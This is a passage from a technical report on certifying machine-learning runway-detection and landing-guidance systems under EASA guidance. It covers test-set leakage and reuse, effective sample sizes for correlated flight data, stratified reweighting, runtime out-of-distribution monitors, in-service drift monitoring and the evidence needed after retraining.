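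The order of the work can also cause leakage. In EASA's process, developers allocate data to the three sets in the last step of data management, after collecting and preparing all of it. By then they may have added rotated or cropped copies of images. If they allocate the images at random, an original can end up in the training set and its rotated copy in the test set. Developers may also have filled in missing values with an average over all the data, including the future test data. Using such an average usually matters less, because one flight has little effect on an average over thousands. It is safer to allocate the original recordings first and process each set separately.

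EASA would not require an applicant who buys a trained model to divide data into three sets, since only a test set is needed. The test set must still be independent of the training data, but the supplier might not disclose that data, so an applicant who tests the model on public images may be using images it was trained on. New recordings from the applicant's own aircraft avoid this problem.

### Splitting by frame, flight, airport or season

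Galibert and colleagues list inappropriate data splits among the common mistakes in developing machine learning. Developers can prevent leakage between neighbouring frames by keeping larger units together, such as all the frames from one flight or one airport. The larger the unit, the less the training and test images have in common:

| Unit kept together | What test and training images can still share | Measured result |
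|---|---|---|
| Frame | The same approach, a fraction of a second apart | Median angle error of 0.4° (Balduzzi and colleagues) |
| Approach or flight | The same runway, perhaps on the same day | 0.4° to 0.9° at three locations (Balduzzi and colleagues) |
| Runway or airport | The same region, season and camera | 1.7° on unseen runways (Balduzzi and colleagues) |
| Season or light | The same runway and camera | An error 21 times as large at night, after training on afternoon images (Paul and colleagues) |

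Daedalean's network had roughly four times the error when the data were split by runway instead of by frame. The comparison is confounded because each set contained different runways, and some are harder than others. The excluded approaches in Florida even produced fewer large errors than the random frames. The last row is only indirect evidence about seasons, since Paul and colleagues changed the light and not the time of year.

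Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, split their data by runway because they judged images of the same runway too similar for a random split. They trained a runway detector on computer-generated images of 22 runways and used another five for validation. On 79 further runways, the detector was wrong on about one image in five, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. They did not train a second detector on a random split, so their results don't show how much better the detector would have scored if the same runways had appeared in both the training and test data.

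Whether the test data must come from new flights or new runways depends on where the system will operate. If a company wants approval for 14 named airports, it can train and test on those airports, provided that the test flights are new, because the aircraft will use the same runways in service. If the company wants approval for any suitable runway, it needs test runways that the network has never seen. Under EASA's guidance on reusing models, a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another.

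Daedalean drew the same distinction in its flight tests. Future Transport-News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a video of eight landings in Florida, some marked "trained runway" and others "untrained runway". Because all eight took place on one day, they provide some evidence about performance on new runways but none about performance in other seasons.

### Using a test set more than once

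Even a separate test set loses its value if developers keep reusing it, which is why EASA warns that acting on a poor test result may invalidate the set.

A developer might test 1,000 models that answer yes-or-no questions about images with fixed random guesses. On a test set of 10,000 images, each scores close to 50%, and some score slightly more by luck. If the developer, seeing only the scores, keeps the models that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of the rest, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote, the combined model scores about 60% on the test set but still only 50% on new images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance, but neither margin applies to a model built from the test scores.

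No serious developer works like this, but adjusting a network after each test has the same effect on a smaller scale. How small depends on what the developers find out. For ten attempts on 100,000 independent test samples, the margins at 95% confidence are:

| What developers learn after each failed attempt | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only that the model failed | 0.55 |
| The error rate, rounded to a whole percentage | 1.5 |
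| Which images the model got wrong | No useful limit |

If developers learn only that a model failed, they know to build another but not what to change. Only ten models are then possible, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover them all with a margin only slightly wider than the 0.43 for a single attempt. If developers learn a rounded error rate each time, the tenth model can depend on nine earlier scores, so about 10¹⁸ models are possible. The inequality still covers them, but with a wider margin. If developers study the failed images, those images in effect become training data.

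Some repeat uses of the test set are part of EASA's own process. The applicant runs the trained model on the test set, then does the same with the version converted for the aircraft's computer. The second run does no harm if the applicant only records the result, but if engineers change the conversion in response, that counts as another attempt.

### Who should hold the test data

Someone therefore has to control what developers learn, but DM-07-5 does not assign this task to anyone. EASA's glossary separately defines independence for assurance work as a separation of responsibilities that makes an evaluation objective. If this definition were applied to test data, people who do not develop the model would control the test set. Paul and colleagues require this in their runway-alignment example, and Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access.

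A separate team in the same company is the cheapest choice to hold the test data, and it knows the camera and the aircraft. But it may come under pressure to explain why a model failed, and each explanation makes the test set less independent, because developers can use it to fit the next version to that set. An outside laboratory or the certification authority could refuse more easily. However, products differ in their cameras and operating conditions, so an outsider would probably have to collect new data for each one. If several companies did share a test set and learned from one another's results, all their attempts would count as uses of the same set.

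A log of test set use is a reasonable compromise. EASA already expects applicants to keep the test set under version control. If applicants also recorded each use and what the developers learned from it, the authority could count the attempts and check that the margin allows for them.

### How many independent samples a flight provides

Test frames can be completely separate from the training data and still resemble one another. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they use this formula for the effective sample size:

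n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames and m is the number from each flight. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors on two frames from the same flight are associated. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if, on each flight, the model gets either every frame right or every frame wrong.

A hundred flights of 10,000 frames each give a million frames. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 1,001, and the million frames are worth about 1,000 independent ones. More filming on the same flights would hardly help:

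| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | n_eff if ρ = 0.01 | n_eff if ρ = 0.1 | n_eff if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 920 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 9,200 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If ρ is 0.1, a company could discard 99% of the frames from its hundred flights and lose only 8% of the information, so it would do better to spend the labelling budget on more flights.

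Even a small difference in error rates between flights can produce a correlation of about 0.1. If a detector makes no errors on nine flights out of ten and is wrong on 10% of the frames of the tenth, its overall error rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.09. Daedalean collected about 20,000 images on roughly 40 approaches in Florida. At a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information about the error rate as about 390 independent images.

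The formula describes the typical size of chance variation, so putting n_eff into Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful estimate but not a strict guarantee. To get a guarantee that holds for any ρ, the company can treat each flight as one observation whose value is the share of its frames that were wrong. A hundred flights then give a margin of 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 0.14 points for a million independent frames. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 flights. At 90 seconds per approach, that is about 460 hours of flying with a runway in view, ten times what Balduzzi and colleagues estimated for collecting a million images.

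Flights can be correlated too, for instance if they all go to the same airport. Dario and colleagues tested on 2,212 images, or about 28 per runway. Treating the images as independent gives a 95% margin of about 1.7 percentage points around their 20% error rate. If the correlation ρ between images of the same runway were 0.1, the margin would be about 3.2 points, and if each runway counted as a single observation, it would be almost 9 points.

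Researchers do not always check that data sets are independent. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies EASA's data objectives to simulated encounters and investigates measures such as the chi-squared test for comparing distributions, but the independence between data sets under DM-07-5 is "assumed rather than assessed". This assumption may be harmless in a simulation, where engineers can draw each encounter afresh, but it would be much riskier for footage from real flights.

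### Why test data differ from operations

Even if a company keeps its test data separate and counts its flights correctly, it can measure the wrong error rate because its test flights are not a random sample of operations. It flies where it has an aircraft, on days when the crew is willing to fly, and often with more care than on an ordinary flight. EASA lists some resulting errors in its means of compliance on data accuracy, such as collecting all data from a single source or developing the system with a different camera from the one used in service.

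Under the objectives, the applicant should evaluate the model on all pairs of operational design domain (ODD) parameters, so that fog at night, for example, is represented in the test images even if it rarely occurs in operation. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it moves the test data further from operational frequencies. Like other deliberately chosen cases, it therefore makes the average test error a biased estimate of the average error in operation.

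Synthetic images also raise the question of whether the network makes the same mistakes on them as on real ones. Dario and colleagues used images from Google Earth Studio that show runways in clear daylight, and the data include no information about weather. The researchers found that 36% of the original training images lay outside the range of aircraft positions in their ODD, and removed them. They left such images in the test set, but by their figures, excluding them lowers the error rate only from 20.2% to 19.6%.

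Every test image was then altered in 15 ways, using five effects, such as fog and blur, at three strengths each. The detector did worse in every case. The altered set has 33,180 images, but they still show the same 79 runways, and the set doesn't indicate how often an aircraft meets fog of each strength. The results can be used to rank the dangers for this detector, but not to estimate its average error in service.

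Under DM-07-5, test data should ideally be real, but synthetic data may be used where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of safe flight. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which approximate a slower, more precise calculation. Their test data may come entirely from that calculation, as could the test data for Collins's cruise-level function.

A company can also use real flights to correct an error rate estimated from synthetic data. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2.5% of 100,000 independent synthetic approaches. The company flies 1,000 real approaches and recreates each one in the simulator. In five pairs the detector is wrong only on the real approach, and in the rest the results agree. This adds 0.5 points to the estimate, so the corrected error rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of about 0.45 points. The real approaches alone would have given a margin of about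 1.1 points. The method reduces the number of real flights needed only if real and synthetic results disagree much less often than the detector is wrong, and the company has to show that with real flights.

### Reweighting

When developers have deliberately collected too many difficult images, they can restore the operational frequencies afterwards. They divide the data into groups, called strata, measure the error in each and weight it by how often that group occurs in service. For example:

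| Condition | Share of real approaches | Independent test images | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Fog | 2% | 5,000 | 10% |

The unweighted average is 5.25%. The weighted average is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10%, or 0.69%, with a 95% margin of about 0.19 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10,000 images would estimate the overall rate slightly more precisely, with a margin of 0.16 points. But it would contain only about 200 foggy images, so the margin for the error rate in fog would be 4.2 points instead of 0.8. The stratified sample is clearly better for a safety assessment, because it measures the error rate in the dangerous condition well and loses little precision on the overall rate.

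The weights assigned to operating conditions are the weakest part of the estimate. If fog occurs on 6% of approaches, the error rate is 1.07%, far outside the stated margin. Weather records can show how often an airport has fog, but not how often pilots choose to land in it, which may change once they have a system that helps them.

Reweighting also cannot compensate for a stratum with no images, so a test set without night images provides no evidence about performance at night. The images within each stratum must still be a fair sample of that stratum. If all the fog images come from one airport, they may not represent fog elsewhere.

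### Sampling whole flights

EASA allows several kinds of sampling during data collection, including simple random, stratified and clustered sampling. Clustered sampling suits aviation well. The company draws flights at random from a schedule or a fleet's records, takes all or some of the frames from each, and then uses the flight as the unit of statistical analysis.

The company can also record a single result for each approach, such as whether the system gave wrong guidance at any point. This avoids the problem of correlated frames and most of the conversion from frame errors to system failures. If the system gave no wrong guidance on 3,000 randomly chosen approaches, the company could claim with 95% confidence that it gives wrong guidance on fewer than one approach in 1,000. The drawback is that each approach counts as only one data point, however long it is.

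### Bounds for dependent data

Learning theory also has bounds that do not require independent samples. They assume instead that dependence fades with time. If a company keeps μ frames, each separated from the next by a gap a, the chance that the measured error is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2με²) + (μ − 1)β(a)

The first term is the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. In the second, β(a) measures how much the frames after a gap depend on those before it, and is zero if they are independent.

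For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, with the permitted 5% split equally between the terms, the company needs about 22,000 frames and a β(a) of about one in a million. Nobody could verify a β(a) that small from 22,000 frames. Assuming it is also doubtful for a landing. Errors stayed correlated for about three seconds on Daedalean's approaches, but a network that misjudges a runway will keep misjudging it until the aircraft lands. Treating each flight as one observation is cruder but much easier to defend.

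### Shadow operation

The most direct remedy is to install the system on aircraft in ordinary service and record its output without showing it to the pilot. The data would then reflect real weather, airports and schedules. Fifty aircraft that each land 400 times a year would provide 18,400 approaches in about 11 months. Engineers could compare the recorded guidance with GPS positions instead of labeling the images by hand, but they could not detect errors smaller than the GPS uncertainty this way.

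The sample still depends on which operators take part. Fifty aircraft from one flying school may use the same few runways, in which case their 18,400 approaches would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Shadow operation also differs from flight that follows the guidance, whichever operators are chosen. In shadow operation, the pilot lands by eye and the camera records a well-flown approach. Once the pilot follows the guidance, an error in height moves the aircraft off its path, and the next images come from positions that the shadow flights seldom recorded. This matters less for advice that a pilot checks against the view outside than for a system in direct control.

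### Can operational data be close enough to i.i.d.?

A company can draw a random sample of operating conditions even if the conditions themselves are not random. If it picks 300 runways at random from a complete list and its runway detector works on all of them, it can be 95% confident that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of the listed runways. This holds even if neighbouring runways look alike, because the selection is random. The same is true for flights drawn at random from a year's records.

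Small departures from the right distribution also have limited effects. If 1% of the inputs in service are of a kind that could not have appeared in the test, the error rate in service can be at most one percentage point higher than in the tested population. That increase is probably tolerable for a detector that is allowed to be wrong on 5% of frames.

One objection to random sampling of operations is that it covers only flights that have already happened. EASA's glossary describes data collected at a different time from the training data as likely to be out of distribution. Service always comes after development, and EASA defines generalisation for data from the same distribution, so a strict reader could conclude that its generalisation bounds never quite apply to an aircraft in service. Tests on the data can reveal a mismatch between the distributions but cannot prove that there is none.

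A small mismatch between the test data and real operations can also cause too many failures when the permitted rate is low. Suppose one landing in 10,000 involves something absent from the test data, such as a new kind of runway lighting, and the system fails on every such landing. For an aircraft that lands once an hour, this alone causes 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the usual limit for major failures.

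Both sides could be right about different claims. Random sampling of flights can support a claim about a detector's average error, at a level of a few per cent, over a known set of airports. It gives much weaker support to a claim about rare system failures, because the untested share of operations can contribute more to the failure rate than all the operations the company has measured.

Companies could test the disputed inference from past flights to later ones. A company might use one season's landings to calculate a 95% upper bound on the error rate at each of 20 airports, then check each bound against a large random sample from the next season. If the two seasons were alike, at most about one of the 20 bounds should fail. If the airports also vary independently, five or more would fail by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so that many failures would be strong evidence against relying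 on last season's data. If the bounds held over several seasons and at new airports, the case for relying on past data would be much stronger, but only for error rates high enough to measure and for conditions that had occurred by then.

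## Monitoring and distribution shift after approval

Error bounds based on last season's landings apply to that season's flights, but operations keep changing. An airline may open a route to a desert airport, a supplier may replace the camera with a newer model, or a manufacturer may fit the system to an aircraft whose camera vibrates more. Pilots who have come to rely on landing guidance may start using it in mist, where they would once have diverted. Any of these changes, which engineers call distribution shift, can raise a network's error rate even though its weights stay the same.

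### Kinds of shift

The probability of meeting an input x whose correct output is y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which output is correct for it. Either can change, and an aircraft can also leave its ODD:

| Change | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(x) | Fog occurs on 6% of approaches instead of 2% | Records of conditions over many flights |
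| Relation between input and correct output, P(y \| x) | A helicopter gets new rotor blades and needs less engine power to lift the same weight | Comparison with correct answers |
| Operation outside the ODD | A pilot uses the guidance in two kilometres of visibility when the ODD requires four | Measurement of visibility |

In the earlier fog example, the first change raises the detector's error rate from 0.69% to 1.07%. Every foggy image is inside the ODD and resembles images from training, so checking images one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. The second change is harder to notice because a weight estimator, for example, would receive ordinary readings and report a weight that was correct before the change but is now wrong.

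Dario and colleagues further divide changes in the inputs into covariate shifts, which alter the form of the data (dusk makes a runway look darker), and semantic shifts, which alter its content (a large painted cross marks the runway as closed).

### Checks in flight

EASA expects the applicant to handle inputs outside the ODD by some combination of detecting them, giving the ML constituent another way to perform its function, and making the whole system safe without it. Detection is fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings, because software can compare each with its permitted range. For images, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator to identify inputs unlike the training data.

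Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with permitted ranges, such as a roll angle of at most 10°.
2. The out-of-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all training images.
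3. The out-of-model-scope monitor works after the network has processed the image. It compares signals inside the network with those recorded during correct detections in training.

The third monitor is there because a network can fail on a familiar image and succeed on an unfamiliar one.

The ODD monitor has no weather information, so it accepts a foggy image taken from a permitted position, although the ODD requires clear daylight. It also needs the aircraft's position, for instance from GPS. A landing system meant as a backup for GPS would lose this check when GPS failed, which is when the pilot would need the system.

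The out-of-distribution monitor will reject some good images by design. If it rejects the most extreme 1% for each of the four properties, it can reject up to 4% of ordinary images. At six images a second, that is up to about 14 rejections a minute.

The right fallback depends on how long the problem is likely to last. A landing system like Daedalean's could respond as follows:

| Check | Possible fallback |
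|---|---|
| An ODD parameter is out of range | Remove the guidance and alert the pilot, because the next picture will probably have the same problem |
| One image looks unfamiliar | Discard it and let the tracker extrapolate; remove the guidance after several in a row |
| The network reports high uncertainty | Give the estimate less weight in the Kalman filter |

The last response works only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, and Daedalean's network was most overconfident on runways absent from its training data. EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A network may estimate aleatory uncertainty well and still give no warning when it processes images of a desert, if its training data included none.

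### Measured detection and false alarms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They broke the network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or threshold markings. The detector checks for 34 of these patterns, and if too few are present, the system should discard the network's answer.

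The researchers tested the detector on image crops that contained a runway and on crops that left out all four runway corners. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it correctly ranks a random pair of crops, one of each kind, 96% of the time.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all alarm thresholds, but a detector on an aircraft has to use one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning, therefore also reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. The two measures can rank detectors differently. For one of the nine kinds of anomaly tested, one detector had fewer false alarms than another but a lower AUROC.

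A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for good and bad images follow normal curves of equal width, it has to reject about 20% of good images to catch 95% of bad ones. If engineers limit false alarms to 1% of good images, it catches about 56% of bad ones. At six images a second, that 1% produces a false alarm about every 17 seconds, so the system would have to wait for several alarms before alerting the pilot.

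Most alarms would also be false because bad images are rare. If one image in 1,000 is bad, and the detector flags 95% of bad images and 20% of good ones, about one alarm in 210 is real.

Combining evidence over time can help. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adapts a standard method for noticing a change in a stream of data. It applies the method to software that predicts the paths of other road users. The results depend on how much the designers know in advance about the change:

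| Knowledge of the change | Average delay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.2 steps | 0.95 |
| None | 12.4 steps | 0.895 |

If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 11 metres before detection in the first case and 17 metres in the second. The false-alarm rate stayed stable because the method's guarantees depend on a model of conditions before the change. The researchers call the system "deployment-ready", but the model of those earlier conditions can go out of date.

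### Evidence for the detector

These detectors get their thresholds or weights from data, so they need their own evidence of generalization. The false-alarm rate is easier to bound, because engineers can run the detector on a random sample of ordinary flights and calculate a test-set bound, as they would for the network it protects.

The detection rate depends on which anomalies are tested, and nobody can draw a random sample of unforeseen situations. If a detector catches all of 300 independent images of smoke, the zero-failure rule supports a claim that it catches at least 99% of such images, but it supports no claim about ice on the lens. The test by Valentin and colleagues has the same limit, because an image with no runway corners is a much more obvious problem than a hazy runway that the network misplaces by 50 metres. They also derived the 512 patterns from the same test images as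 the evaluation crops, so the test was not fully independent of the detector's development.

A safety assessment must determine whether the network is wrong, which is different from whether the image is unusual. Dario and colleagues therefore measure how many wrong results a monitor rejects and how many it accepts, as well as how many correct results it rejects. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of images, and its monitor rejects 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones. The error rate among accepted results falls to about 5%, but the monitor rejects the results for 24% of all images.

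Some detectors learn only from ordinary images, with no labels for right and wrong. EASA could treat this as unsupervised learning, which it limits to assurance level D. A level C function might then be unable to rely on such a detector for safety.

### Recording and evaluating data from service

EASA uses two further objectives to catch changes that appear only over many flights. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record in service. The data should reveal events or trends that reduce the safety margin, and show whether the design assumptions still hold, including those about the ODD. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For the landing system, these might be:

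| Element of SA-03 | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of approaches in fog |
| Target value | 2%, the share used to weight the test results |
| Evaluation period | 2,000 approaches |
| Threshold | More than 52 approaches in fog |

If the share is still 2%, there will be 40 foggy approaches on average, and more than 52 only about 3% of the time. If the share has doubled, the count will almost certainly exceed 52. This calculation assumes that approaches are independent, but fog comes in spells that affect many flights at once, so a real programme would need a longer period or a higher threshold.

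For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. These are scheduled checks that engineers propose when a safety analysis depends on finding a hidden failure in time. There is no guidance yet for other domains, such as air traffic management. EASA also suggests repeating the original safety assessment with data from service. In the fog example, this would mean recalculating the error rate with the new weights.

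When the data suggest a danger, the manufacturer investigates and reports it under existing rules, and EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA relies on its existing continued operational safety programme. If conditions move outside the range the developer considered before approval, the FAA would handle the problem as it does for conventional systems. It also expects data from service to show how urgently a deficiency needs correcting.

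Pilots may resist the collection of this data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent and within the scope of the originally certified system. Under these conditions, a manufacturer might be able to use a landing system's recordings to monitor that system but not to train a new product.

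### Noticing a doubled failure rate

An applicant could also choose the failure rate itself as the metric. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the manufacturer wants to notice if the rate doubles. It counts the failures N over T hours and raises an alarm if there are at least c. The expected number is μ = 10⁻⁵ · T at the old rate and 2μ at the new one. To keep false alarms to 5% and notice the doubling 95% of the time, the manufacturer needs

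P(N ≥ c | μ) ≤ 0.05 and P(N ≥ c | 2μ) ≥ 0.95

If failures are independent, the smallest solution is c = 23 with μ of about 15.7, which takes 1.57 million hours. Smaller fleets may never get that far:

| Change to notice | Chance of noticing | Alarm at | Hours needed | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each | 50 aircraft flying 400 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles | 95% | 23 failures | 1.57 million | 6 months | 79 years |
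| Rate doubles | 80% | 15 failures | 910,000 | 4 months | 45 years |
| Rate rises tenfold | 95% | 3 failures | 63,000 | 8 days | 3 years |

In the first row, the fleet has about 31 failures at the doubled rate before the manufacturer can expect to detect the change, roughly 16 more than it would have had at the original rate. If crews report only half the failures, the manufacturer needs twice as many hours to detect it.

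More frequent events give an earlier warning. Suppose the tracker corrects a brief network error once in 100 hours. The manufacturer could detect a doubling of that rate after about 1,570 hours, which the smaller fleet flies in a month. The warning is useful only if such errors become more frequent when real failures do. The same condition applies to using leading indicators under UL 4600.

### Retraining and the old test set

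The usual remedy for a shift is to retrain the network on recent data. This changes the weights, so evidence about the old weights no longer applies:

| Evidence | What retraining means for it |
|---|---|
| ODD and safety requirements | Stay valid unless the company wants to change them |
| Completeness and representativeness of data | Need checking for the new data |
| Test error, confidence limit and robustness tests | Need renewal, because they describe the old network |
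| Comparison of the trained and onboard versions | Needs repeating |
| Detectors that use the network's internal signals | Need refitting and new tests, because those signals have changed |
| Failure record in service | Starts again, unless other evidence links the two versions |

The old test set can still be used to evaluate the retrained network if its images have stayed out of the new training data and developers have not used its results to guide the retraining. But the company is probably retraining because operations have changed, in which case the old test set no longer represents current operations. It can show whether the new network still works in the old conditions, while a second test set from recent flights measures the error in the new conditions. The company should set aside whole flights for this second set before it trains on the rest.

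For a small update, the company can also compare the old and new networks on a large random sample of images from current operations, without labelling them. As with the conversion for the aircraft's computer, the error rate can rise by at most the rate at which the two networks disagree. To limit the new network's error rate this way, the company must know the old network's error rate in those operations. The limit is pessimistic when the update works well, because every corrected mistake counts as a disagreement.

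Frequent updates require new assurance each time, and they also weaken monitoring. Even with the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, detecting a doubled failure rate takes about six months, so a company that replaced the network every month would never collect enough hours on one version.

### Learning in service

This problem would be most severe for a network that learned in flight. The FAA points out that nobody could qualify each version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The network might learn something inaccurate, or something true of one airport but not of others. If each aircraft learned separately, 1,000 aircraft would soon carry 1,000 different networks, and their failures could no longer be pooled as evidence about any one of them. An aircraft also seldom has the correct answers in flight, so the network could be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct.

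### Proposals for planned updates

EASA's 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would let models learn only on the ground. EASA told Halldale that companies would introduce new models through "controlled and documented change processes" and monitor them continuously in service. In its September 2026 status paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

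*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to existing certification processes. It draws on expert interviews, standards and earlier research, and finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague.

The published accounts of these proposals do not describe a way for an authority to approve a series of updates in advance. A plan for doing this would have to specify where new data come from, how developers retrain the network, how many independent test samples they use, and what result counts as a pass.

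The plan would also have to limit the risk over the whole series of tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a network that does not meet its requirement. If a company submits ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total risk to 5%, each test may have only a 0.5% chance of passing an inadequate network. For a permitted error rate of one in 1,000, a test without failures then needs about 5,300 independent samples instead of 3,000. The plan must count rejected candidates as well as released versions, because a company that tries ten networks for a single update also has ten chances of passing an inadequate one.
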